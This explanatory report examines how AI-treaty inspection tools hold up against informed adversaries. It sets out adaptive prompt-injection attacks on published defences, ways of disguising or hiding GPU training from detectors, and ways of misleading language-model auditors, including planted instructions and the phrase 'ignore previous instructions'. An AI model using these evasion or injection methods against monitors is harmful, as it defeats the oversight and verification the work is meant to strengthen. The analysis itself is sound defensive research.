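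Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* that developers had been testing their defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or against automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Such tests made language models look safer than they were. The researchers attacked 12 published defences, adapting their attacks to the design of each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. Others were meant to stop indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a document so that a model reading it follows them instead of its own.

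The team used four kinds of attack. One used gradients. Another trained a second language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its attacks worked. A third kept a population of candidate attacks, had a language model produce variations on the best, and discarded the rest. The fourth was a public competition among more than 500 people. All four follow the same loop of proposing an attack, scoring the result, and using the score to choose the next attempt.

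| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text with special symbols | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction optimised to block known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Every case tested |
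| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect attacks | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model repeating a secret | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time with a different request and compares its actions | 95% |

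The percentages are best compared with earlier results, not with each other, because Nasr and colleagues tested the defences on different tasks. The original papers for most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero. Fixed attacks beat Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, and MetaSecAlign 2% of the time.

Secrecy gave the MELON defence some protection, but not much. An attacker who knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76% of the time. An attacker who had the paper and the code succeeded 95% of the time, because they could write text that behaved differently in MELON's two runs.

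Separate detectors failed because many successful attacks looked like ordinary office notes. A detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many harmless documents, and stacking several detectors did not fix this. An inspector's designers would face the same problem.

People were the most effective attackers. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A state could certainly afford to hire 500 people to practise on a copy of an inspector, though by late 2026 it might not need human attackers.

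### Newer models against newer attackers

Newer models resist attacks better, at least when the attacks are of a fixed strength. Gray Swan, a company that organises competitions to attack AI models, built a test from 1,804 successful prompt injections, chosen partly because they transferred well between models. An attacker with 15 tries had a 6.5% chance of fooling Claude Fable 5 and a 1.0% chance of fooling its successor, Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic, most other companies' models scored between 24% and 53%. Newer models also did better on tasks in which a model operates a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attackers had breached Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards, in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. In September, attackers with 200 attempts per scenario breached Fable 5.1 in two of 14 scenarios on such tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)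 for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

Then the attackers improved too. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns by practising on 40 coding scenarios, and it broke Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of them. Gray Swan trained a stronger version for longer and on a wider range of attacks. That version broke Fable 5.1 in 38 of the 40 scenarios and succeeded in 57% of all its attempts. It broke Opus 5 in all 40.

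All the successful attacks on the Fable 5.1 product came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers when the product's filter for dangerous cybersecurity content blocks a request. The filter blocked about 64% of the requests, and none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 may be much more robust than its predecessors in this setting. But the original Shade had practised on earlier Claude models and was then run unchanged on newer ones. If the same is true of the stronger version, an attacker who practised on Fable 5.1 itself might do better. Even a robust inspector would be of little use if a weaker model sometimes replaced it.

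A low success rate per attempt can mislead. In the same tests, the original Shade succeeded against Opus 5 with safeguards on in only 0.39% of its attempts, but those successes were spread over 11 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know their target's exact set-up and risk discovery with every try. But the test is realistic for inspection, because a prover with a copy of the inspector knows the set-up and can fail in private as often as it likes.

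Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result with a different method in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). They note that human attacks collected in Gray Swan's competitions now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, so they used AI agents as attackers. Eight teams of two agents shared notes and a table of the best attempts so far, and could make 320 attempts in total on each of 100 scenarios. In each scenario, a model was using software tools for a user, and the agents altered the text that one of the tools returned to try to make the model take an unrelated, harmless action. An attempt counted as a success only if the model took almost exactly the intended action.

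The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the defending model resisted every attempt.

| Defending model | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
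| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon seemed unbeatable until it was used to attack itself. Each generation of Gemini resisted attacks better than the last, but whoever has the newest model can use it to attack as well as to defend. An inspector whose weights both states have approved may also be hard to replace quickly, while a prover can switch to a better attacker as soon as one appears. The low scores of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are also a problem because these are open-weight models, and rivals would probably want an inspector that anyone can download and examine.

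The agents in Kurakin and colleagues' tests attacked without using gradients, so the weights themselves gave them no advantage. A private copy would still help, because it lets an attacker read the model's written reasoning. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could see Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning, Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 92%. Keeping a record of what worked helped attackers much more. In another test, Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without a starting list of known strategies but recorded what worked from one scenario to the next. Flash's resistance over 150 attempts was 5%, compared with 35% when Argon kept no record. A prover preparing for inspections that continue for years could build up a very large record.

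Some defences have done better by relying less on the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that depended on the model protecting itself eventually failed, but a conventional program that checked each answer before releasing it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) compared ten defences and likewise found that some built into the surrounding system still gave protection against adaptive attacks. An inspector could use this approach to stop its model leaking a prover's secrets, since a program can ensure that only one of two words is released. But the inspector needs a model because no simple program can judge compliance, so no simple program can check whether "compliant" was the right word.

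A measured success rate depends on the attacker as well as the defence. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack in the *AutoDojo* tests but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues, using a more intensive search and a different set-up, got 71% past it. An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method meant to resist prompt injection, reports that an automated attack on its models in most cases never succeeded, and so had no successes to learn from. The paper warns that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Researchers working on images had learned much the same from attacks that failed because the gradients were useless.

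All these prompt-injection figures concern models tricked into following an instruction. An inspector must also resist plain lies. A model that spotted every injected command could still accept a false job description as true, because the description contains no instruction. Separate experiments test how well models audit files written to mislead them.

### A guarantee for small changes

Tests can't rule out an attack that nobody has thought of, so some researchers have looked for mathematical guarantees. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight bound in 2019. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all, and gives the most common answer. A small change to the input has little effect, because the noisy copies of the original and of the altered version largely overlap.

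Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. No change smaller than R can alter the system's answer, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the two values are 2.326 and −2.326. Their difference is 4.652, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. In practice the system estimates the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds with very high confidence rather than certainty. It holds against any attacker, including one with the weights and unlimited computing power.

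R is a straight-line distance, found by squaring the change to each feature, adding the squares, and taking the square root. Small changes to many features can therefore add up to a large distance. The prover who lowered 1,000 power readings by 0.1 each moved the record a distance of √(1,000 × 0.1²), or about 3.16, well outside the guaranteed distance of 1.16. Spread evenly, a distance of 1.16 allows a change of only 0.037 per reading. To cover 3.16 with the same probabilities, the system would need noise of about 1.36, more than 13 times the 0.1 change to each reading. That much noise would probably also hide the difference between training and inference, which would lower the probabilities.

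A more basic difficulty for inspection is that the guarantee covers only inputs close to the one the system receives, and a prover has no reason to keep a false record close to the true one. It can replace a whole log with one from a day without violations, or have a language model rewrite every file in a project. The distance between the two records could then be hundreds of times R. Smoothing methods for text, which randomly remove or mask words, have the same limitation because they cover only a limited number of changed words.

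The guarantee also doesn't establish that the answer is right. If the prover submits a convincing forgery, the system may report "compliant" and give a valid proof that small changes to the forgery would not alter the verdict. An inspector could catch forgeries that only just pass by treating any verdict with a small R as suspicious. But a prover with a copy of the model would compute R itself and keep adjusting the forgery until R was large enough to avoid suspicion.

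Smoothing is more useful when the prover can make only small changes, such as slightly biasing a sealed meter. The designers would have to establish that limit by other means.

### When the disguise has to work

Most of these attackers had more freedom than a prover may have. Someone attacking an image classifier can set each pixel independently, and the altered picture only has to fool the model. A prover hiding a training run still wants a trained model at the end, and its power readings have to come from real machines. Requirements like these make Δ smaller, which can make a weak detector much harder to fool.

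Adding a trusted meter that records the building's total electricity use for the day blocks the attack that moved the simple inspector's score by 1.0, without retraining the inspector. The prover can still shift power between the 1,000 readings, but the changes must add up to zero. Since every reading has the same weight, 0.01, the score changes by 0.01 times that sum, which is also zero.

The same meter would be worthless if the inspector gave 500 of the readings a weight of 0.01 and the other 500 a weight of −0.01, perhaps because it looked for a rhythm in the power draw rather than a high total. The prover could then lower the first 500 readings by 0.1 and raise the others by 0.1, which would reduce the score by 1.0 without changing the total. A physical constraint therefore helps only if it stops the prover from changing what the inspector relies on. That may be hard to check when the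 inspector is a neural network with millions of weights.

A prover that must keep its training useful can also be left with a difference too large to disguise. Scher and Thiergart estimated such a difference between the data traffic of training and that of inference. An inspector relying on it would not need to be robust to tiny changes, because they would not bring the traffic close to the boundary between the two.

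The prover has more freedom with code. The program must produce the right result, but the prover can still change names, reorder steps, add comments and insert instructions that have no effect. Running the program would show what it computes, even if its comments are misleading, but not whether the prover ran it on the day in question.

An attacker can sometimes succeed despite physical effects it cannot control. In 2018 Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok 3D-printed a toy turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle from most angles. They could not control the camera or the light, so they optimised the turtle's surface over many simulated viewpoints at once, which required a more visible pattern. A prover could likewise optimise its disguise over simulated weather and varying workloads. The disguise would have to be larger than one designed for a single exact reading, and would probably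 slow the training more. Experiments are needed to show how much more, and researchers have begun testing this on readings from data-centre chips.

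## How did a detector of hidden AI training fare against informed evaders?

The closest existing test of inspection against an informed opponent comes from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). The two researchers built a classifier to detect whether a chip is training a model from the chip's own monitoring readings. They then spent five rounds trying to fool it themselves, in the last round as an evader who knew exactly how it worked.

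### Five rounds

GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, come with software that reports what they are doing. The detector took nine readings from this software every second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. None of these exposes a model's weights or its training data. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to data-centre processors. The runs included training, inference and other heavy work such as graphics rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

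For each 30-second window of readings, the detector computes 166 statistics, such as how much the power draw varies and whether it repeats regularly. Two random forests then classify the window. Each forest is a collection of several hundred decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the statistics, and the trees vote on the answer. The first forest separates AI work from everything else, and the second separates training from inference. The second forest ignores the absolute levels of power and memory use, so an evader can't pass just by imitating the levels of a different chip.

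A simpler linear model, which adds up weighted statistics, was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the random forest. A fixed rule based on how much arithmetic a job does for each byte it moves would fail, because 101 of 286 non-training jobs fell within the range typical of training.

The researchers tried 20 families of evasion. After each round they retrained the detector on the new disguises, and it then caught every disguise of a kind it had trained on. To see whether it could also catch unfamiliar kinds, they retrained it with one family left out and tested it on that family. The table shows the range of detection rates in each round.

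| Round | What the evader tried | Detector as it stood before the round | Retrained, but without the family being tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how heavily the chip worked | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other kinds of computing | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training look like inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combining disguises | 83–100% | 98–100% |
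| 4, several GPUs | Spreading a disguise over several chips | 71–100% | At least 99.6% |
| 5 | Using full knowledge of the detector | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Over the whole collection, the detector was 98.2% accurate and had a false positive rate of 3.06%, but its average detection rate for families left out of training was 95.2% for the 18 families in the first four rounds and 92.2% with the two white-box families included. It did best when several GPUs trained a model together, because they exchange data in patterns that inference doesn't produce, and an evader has to disguise that traffic as well as the power draw.

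### Who moves last

Every figure in the right-hand column of the table comes from a detector that Rahman and Tajdari retrained after the evader had acted. The column therefore gives weaker support than it seems to for their conclusion that defenders have a structural advantage.

Suppose the two states with declared data centres write a detector into their agreement and run it unchanged for years. The prover can study it and prepare a disguise, but the verifier cannot respond. The relevant figures are then those for the detector as it stood before the round. The low end of each range matters most, because the prover will use whichever disguise works best. In the white-box round, the low end was 6%, so the best disguise escaped detection 94% of the time.

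The low end had risen from 6% in the first round to 20%, 48% and then at least 71%. Practice against old disguises may have helped the detector with new ones, but the later disguises may also have been weaker. The entire gain disappeared once the evader could see how the detector worked.

Retraining also requires examples of the disguises. The defender had labelled recordings of every disguise because the same researchers played both sides. A real prover would keep a working disguise secret, so the verifier would have to think of it independently or learn about it from a whistleblower.

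Regular updates would let the verifier respond periodically, but if both states have to approve each new version, the prover receives it before it enters service and can start rehearsing again. The 43% to 87% detection rate doesn't cover this case, because the evader in round five designed its disguises against the round-four detector, and the researchers then measured how well a retrained successor caught them. They did not run a sixth round in which the evader studied the successor. They call for more white-box rounds to learn whether resistance builds up or whether an evader with full access can always win.

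The two ends of that range are averages for two kinds of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The detector caught 87% of disguised fine-tuning that adjusted the whole model, but 43% when the evader used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a lighter method that trains only a small number of weights. The 43% rate is poor for enforcing a rule against all training. It matters less for a rule against building large new models, because that takes far more than a light adjustment to an old one.

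The paper's most encouraging result doesn't apply to the most dangerous opponent. All four families of multi-GPU evasion come from round four, before the evader had white-box access, and the paper lists no white-box attack on a machine with several GPUs. The largest machines tested had eight GPUs. A treaty on frontier models would mainly concern runs on many thousands of chips by a state that knows the detector, and no test has included either a run of that size or an evader of that kind.

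Rahman and Tajdari call white-box access "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. A reply published in July 2026 objected that rivals who distrust each other need a detector that both can examine. The inspected party would therefore get the detector under the agreement, so white-box access should be the starting assumption. A national regulator watching companies on its own territory can keep its detector secret, and a leak would be a disaster, but the reply is right about inspections between rival states. It suggests publishing the detector, keeping only the schedule of measurements secret, and relying for the rest on physical signs of training that are expensive to remove.

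### What it costs to hide training

The main physical sign of hidden training is its energy use. When a model trains on a piece of text, it first processes the text as it would in inference (the forward pass). A backward pass then works out how to adjust the weights, and takes about twice as much computation. A training step therefore takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass on the same text. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an evader can change when this extra energy is used, but can't avoid using it without giving up the training.

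An evader can also spread the energy thinly by mixing training with ordinary inference. Suppose it trains on a fraction p of the tokens it processes, a token being a word or part of a word, and only runs inference on the rest. If a forward pass costs one unit per token, then

average cost per token = 1 + 2p

and, compared with open training on the same chips,

time needed = (1 + 2p) / 3p

If the evader trains on one token in 20, the average energy per token rises by only 10%, but training takes about seven times as long (1.1/0.15).

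| Share of tokens used for training | Rise in average energy per token | Time for a run that would openly take three months |
|---|---|---|
| All | 200% | 3 months |
| 1 in 2 | 100% | 4 months |
| 1 in 5 | 40% | 7 months |
| 1 in 20 | 10% | 22 months |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 8½ years |

A patient government could easily tolerate the delay for a small run, since fine-tuning that would take two days takes about two weeks at one token in 20. A very large run would take 22 months instead of three, and rivals could overtake the model before it is finished. The verifier may not need to catch the small runs. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a verification system should ideally make evasion either very likely to be caught or "too small to be consequential".

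But the size of the delay depends on how many chips the evader has. If one token in 20 is used for training, training takes up 0.15/1.1 of the computation, or about 14%. An operator with 100,000 chips could do as much hidden training as an open operator with nearly 14,000. If it has enough paying customers to supply the inference, it doesn't need to run decoys. The energy argument implies a limit on the share of a data centre that can secretly train, and such a limit restrains a state with few chips much more than a state with many.

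The verifier also has to notice the extra 10%, which requires knowing how many tokens the chips processed and how much energy honest work should have used. The operator supplies the token count, and honest work varies in how much energy it uses. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, point out that a chip draws more power while reading a prompt than while generating an answer, so a change in what customers ask for could also shift the average. They write that total energy limits the amount of hidden computation only weakly when the operator is an adversary.

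Reinforcement learning weakens the argument further. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and learns from the scores. The calculation above treats inference as a useless decoy, but here it is most of the training computation. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes developers using 95% of their computing power, all of it under inspection, to generate attempts, and the other 5%, in covert data centres, to update the weights. Training might then be about as efficient as before. The developers would still have to keep sending updated models back to the inspected site, and limits on that site's bandwidth could slow this down.

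### When the readings may be false

An evader who can falsify the readings doesn't need to disguise the training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) explains that software under the operator's control reads the chip's counters. The operator could invent the numbers or replay readings recorded on a day when it complied, and no improvement to the classifier would prevent this. Rahman and Tajdari accept this, and make their results conditional on three protections. The operator must be unable to alter the readings at their source, the hardware must sign them so that nobody can swap in others on the way to the verifier, and the verifier must know that the agreed program is analysing them.

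In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested whether a verifier could learn anything if it trusted neither the GPU nor the computer that controls it. They gave the GPU three kinds of computational puzzle, each meant to occupy a different part of the chip, and timed the answers. The answers came back later when a language model was running at the same time, because it competed for the same circuits.

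The fourth test checks what is in the GPU's memory. The verifier fills a large part of it with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that needs this data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, NVIDIA's data-centre chip from 2022, this took more than 350 milliseconds longer. A language model with 72 billion parameters didn't fit in the remaining memory, so it displaced some of the data and caused a visible delay.

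These tests indicate whether a chip is busy or its memory is full, so they could help enforce a rule that certain chips must stand idle. At a data centre that is allowed to run models but not train them, the chips are supposed to be busy, so a slow answer would not be evidence of a violation. The tests also burden honest operators, because the puzzles use power and slow down other work, and the memory test reserves space that a customer's model could have used. Monfared and colleagues describe the measurements as rough indicators, set no thresholds and give no error rates. They do not claim that the tests would withstand a determined adversary, and they accept that another GPU of the same model could answer in place of the one being tested.

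### Meters that the verifier owns

A verifier can instead measure the electricity going into the machine. Rahman and Tajdari put a smart plug on one of their workstations and compared its readings with the GPU's. During honest work, the whole computer used 68 to 80 watts more than the GPU reported using. Several disguises kept the main processor so busy that the gap grew to between 180 and 230 watts, which the GPU's own readings didn't show. A follow-up project on the funding site Manifund, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, plans to add a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors, because an evader could falsify the software readings.

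Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200, a later NVIDIA chip. From five-second recordings, their random forest distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on AI models that were not in its training data. They then tested four ways of disguising training, each time using a detector that had not been trained on the disguise being tested. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, a diluted form of LoRA, the same kind of method that did best against Rahman and Tajdari's detector. Adding a rule that looks for a brief dip in current when the weights change raised that figure to at least 98%. The researchers wrote the rule after seeing the disguise, so here too the evader had no chance to respond to the final detector.

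The four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. At those rates, a three-month run would take about four to ten months. The evader loses less this way than by training on one token in 20, and a government that wanted the model badly enough might well accept the delay.

Kimpson and colleagues tested a detector that reads a less intrusive meter, placed where power enters the whole facility, against an operator who knows how the detector works, including its settings and alarm threshold. Chips training together alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, which makes the facility's power draw rise and fall in the same rhythm. The detector uses a method from sonar to track this rhythm as it drifts. When the operator did not try to hide training, the detector found at least 96% of training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false positive rate of 1%.

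Only one of eight disguises often defeated the detector. It made the amount of work vary greatly from one training step to the next, and its strongest form hid 73% of the five-minute windows. Real training lasts much longer than five minutes, so Kimpson and colleagues also added up the evidence over a day, using a threshold that would wrongly flag about one in a thousand days of honest use, and caught 87% of the runs. The disguise didn't slow the chips down, but in a small experiment the model learned less from each token, so the operator needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. Another version needed 267% more and was always caught within six hours. A three-month run would take about six months with the first version and eleven with the second.

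The 87% figure probably overstates how often the test would catch a prover that can rehearse. The runs that escaped occurred only at certain training rhythms, and in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence did not accumulate at all, so the test would not have caught them however long it ran. A prover with a copy of the detector could look for those rhythms in advance and use one if its equipment allowed. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data for the facility, and measured how much evasion impaired learning on a model with only 30 million parameters. An operator could also defeat the meter by installing batteries that smooth out the rise and fall in power use. The verifier would then have to put a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

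All these detectors look for training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes a detector that looks for anything other than the work the operator has declared. The verifier records the current drawn by each permitted kind of work, and the detector learns only from those recordings. Disguised training must therefore resemble the declared work, which is harder than not looking like training. On a single H200 running a small model, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows containing hidden training. It also caught all 188 short bursts of training hidden within inference on the test day, typically after three seconds, with one false alarm in nearly nine hours of permitted work. However, none of the evaders had adapted to this detector, and an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared.

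The weak point is the set of reference recordings, because the operator controls the chip while the verifier makes them. In one test, Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, and detection of one kind of hidden training fell to zero. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work that might have revealed the failure. Testing it with ordinary training would not have revealed the failure either, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of that. Kimpson compares the problem to establishing that a template warhead is genuine. The verifier would have to witness the recordings and make sure that the operator could not train during them.

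## Can a language model audit files written to mislead it?

A detector of hidden training can't show what data a model learned from or what its owner uses it for. A chip's power draw looks much the same whether a model is helping a student with chemistry or helping someone design a nerve agent. To check rules about training data or use, someone has to read files that were mostly written by the inspected party.

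### Rules about meaning

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists rules that the United States and China might agree on. One would limit them to running models on an approved list. Another would ban certain uses of approved models, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that a state may deploy a powerful model widely only after someone has evaluated its risks to international security and judged them manageable.

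A simple program can check whether a model is on the approved list, for instance by comparing hashes, but deciding whether a model belongs on the list, or whether a conversation amounts to a banned use, takes judgement. A program that searched for suspicious words would flag a toxicology lecture and miss a weapons project whose staff called the toxin "the product". Cankaya considers the banned use of an approved model the hardest violation to detect. The chips and the model would be as declared, and only the content of the conversations would break the rules.

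AI companies already use language models for this kind of judgement. Cankaya cites Clio, Anthropic's system for analysing how customers use Claude. Clio gives staff only high-level summaries and has detected coordinated misuse, but Anthropic deliberately did not connect it to automatic enforcement. A mistake by a treaty inspector could be more serious than one by Clio, because it could start a diplomatic dispute rather than waste a few hours of an employee's time.

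Cankaya also describes an inspector agent by Hausenloy and Li, in which Claude reads a recorded trace and returns a verdict, its confidence, and the signals it relied on. Their demonstration used chip readings such as power and temperature to tell training from inference and to classify models by size. A prover has little room to plant misleading text in numerical readings like these, but much more in files.

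### Committing, reading and signing

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, published a design for an inspector that reads private files. The prover holds the files, the verifier asks questions about them, and an auditor, which is a language-model agent, finds the answers. The auditor runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed-off part of a processor meant to hide its contents even from the machine's owner. Through attestation, the hardware signs a statement of which code is running, so both sides can check that it is the published auditor. An audit then works as follows:

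1. The prover computes a hash of every file and then a single hash of the whole list, and signs both. It also limits how many questions the verifier may ask, for example 40, and how often the auditor may consult the files for each question, for example 50 times.
2. The verifier sends the auditor a true-or-false question.
3. The auditor lists the files, searches them, and opens the ones it wants. The prover's software carries out these requests. The auditor hashes each file it receives and stops the audit if the hash differs from the one on the list.
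4. Both sides add every request and reply to a running hash, and sign it.
5. The auditor answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". An ordinary program blocks any other output.
6. The prover countersigns the answer, and the auditor gives the verifier a certificate.
7. At the end, the auditor writes a full report of what it read and how it reached each answer, and encrypts the report so that only the prover can open it.

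The running hash in step 4 is

Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, qᵢ, aᵢ)

where qᵢ is the auditor's request number i and aᵢ is the reply. The starting value, H₀, comes from the hash of the file list and the terms of the session. Since each value depends on the previous one, changing a single word in the third reply would change every later value, including the final one that both sides signed. The prover therefore can't claim afterwards that it showed the auditor something else.

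The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a similar audit for software agents whose owners want to keep their code secret. A model in a TEE reads the code and scores it for known vulnerabilities, unsafe dependencies and backdoors. Attestation ties the score to the hash of that code, so the owner can't earn a good score with one program and run another under its name.

### What forty questions can reveal

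A choice between four answers carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. The most that a session of 40 questions can reveal through its answers is therefore

40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits

This limit holds even if the verifier tricks the model into trying to reveal more, because an ordinary program checks the output.

One 80-bit session can't carry a 256-bit encryption key, but four could, so the limit has to cover all audits of the same files. A verifier could also use 40 true-or-false questions, each halving the remaining range, to find any whole number up to about 1.1 trillion, such as the exact number of parameters in an unreleased model. Rowstron suggests that the prover could approve each question before the auditor answers it, which would stop such an obvious line of questioning.

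The 80 bits also exclude what the timing of answers reveals. A quick answer may suggest that the auditor found the answer in the first file it opened. Rowstron mentions holding every answer until a fixed time has passed, such as 20 minutes, but did not build this. With that delay, 40 questions would take more than 13 hours.

### Twenty-one codebases

Rowstron tested a prototype on 21 computer science papers with published code, and treated the code as private. A language model acting for the verifier received each paper and five general questions, which it broke into smaller ones for the auditor. Two of the general questions were about how the code compared with the paper. The other three were only about the code: whether it seemed complete and tested, whether it was of prototype or production quality, and whether its cryptography was correct.

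Rowstron then repeated the audits, but gave the verifier's model the wrong paper, picked at random from the other 20.

| General question | With the right paper | With a wrong paper |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement what the paper describes? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 21 no |
| Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no |
| Three questions about the code alone | 63 answers | 18 of the 63 answers changed |

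The five unexpected answers in the middle column appear to be correct. The published code for one system, StreamBox, lacked the main components that its paper described. Another project's code lacked the scripts for its experiments, which its authors had apparently stored in a different branch. The prototype also noticed that the code for an early draft of *Agentic Witnessing* itself lacked the limits on questions described in the text.

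The wrong-paper results show that the system doesn't approve everything. But a random wrong paper is an easy test, because nobody had rewritten the code to look as though it matched. The 18 changed answers are more worrying for an inspection, since the code was the same both times. In five cases the answer on cryptography switched between yes and no. Rowstron thinks the changed answers were mostly borderline. Still, a government would have good reason to complain if identical files failed one inspection and passed the next.

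Rowstron also had Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool, answer the questions with full access to the code. It agreed with all of the audit's answers on whether code and paper matched, and disagreed with 11 of the other 63. In two projects it found no trace of the insecure home-made cryptography that the audit had reported. The comparison isn't very independent, because both systems used Gemini models and the tool had access to the verdicts it was checking. Rowstron did not check every statement by hand.

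Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes and used 23 to 54 small questions. Seven of the 21 audits needed more than 40 questions, so the example limit might be too tight for an audit this broad. At two bits per question, 54 questions could release 108 bits.

The prototype didn't achieve the secrecy the design is meant to provide. Rowstron's processor lacked the needed security features, so the trial used an emulated TEE and emulated attestation. The model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ran on Google's servers, and the auditor had to send it material from the files. Rowstron describes a version with a small open-weight model inside the TEE, which would be more private but less capable. Rowstron expects newer hardware to eventually protect the larger models too.

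In the prototype, the prover supplies the account key for the remote model and can choose which company's model to use. This might suit a business that already has a confidentiality agreement with that company. Between rival states, the arrangement would be a serious weakness, because a government that controls its AI companies could have one of them alter the model's answers, and attestation of the auditor's own code would not reveal it.

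### Nobody tried to deceive the auditor

Rowstron reports no test in which a prover planted instructions or wrote misleading files. The researchers who published the 21 codebases didn't know about the auditor, so they had no reason to fool it. Rowstron did ask the prototype whether its own code contained a good attempt to extract private information. The prototype found an attempt but rated it low quality, partly because it didn't use phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". That attack also concerned a verifier stealing secrets rather than a prover misleading the auditor.

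Rowstron also checked a mathematical model of the protocol in which the prover showed conflicting versions of a file, replayed old signatures and tried to forge certificates. This check established that if the verifier accepts the result, any injected text the auditor read appears in the signed record. The check didn't cover whether the auditor would obey that text.

People have fooled language models that judge submitted work. In 2024 Zheng, Pang and colleagues attacked AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares answers from two AI systems. They answered every question with the same irrelevant text, designed to confuse the judge about what it was comparing, and achieved a win rate of 86.5%. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be favourable. Newer models resist such tricks better, but a prover could spend months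 preparing its files.

A proper test would resemble the last round of Rahman and Tajdari's experiment. One team would get a copy of the auditor and a codebase that breaks a rule, and would rewrite the files, keeping the code working, until the copy passed them. Other researchers would then measure how often the real auditor caught the violation and how often it flagged honest code.

### A signed record of the deception

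A prover could add a code comment telling the auditor to ignore errors. This is indirect prompt injection, and Rowstron concedes that the auditor can't avoid reading such text because it has to read the files to judge them. The design relies instead on the signed record. The prover has to plant the text before the audit starts and can't adjust it after seeing what the auditor opens. The prover then signs a transcript that contains the text, and Rowstron describes this as a constant threat to the prover.

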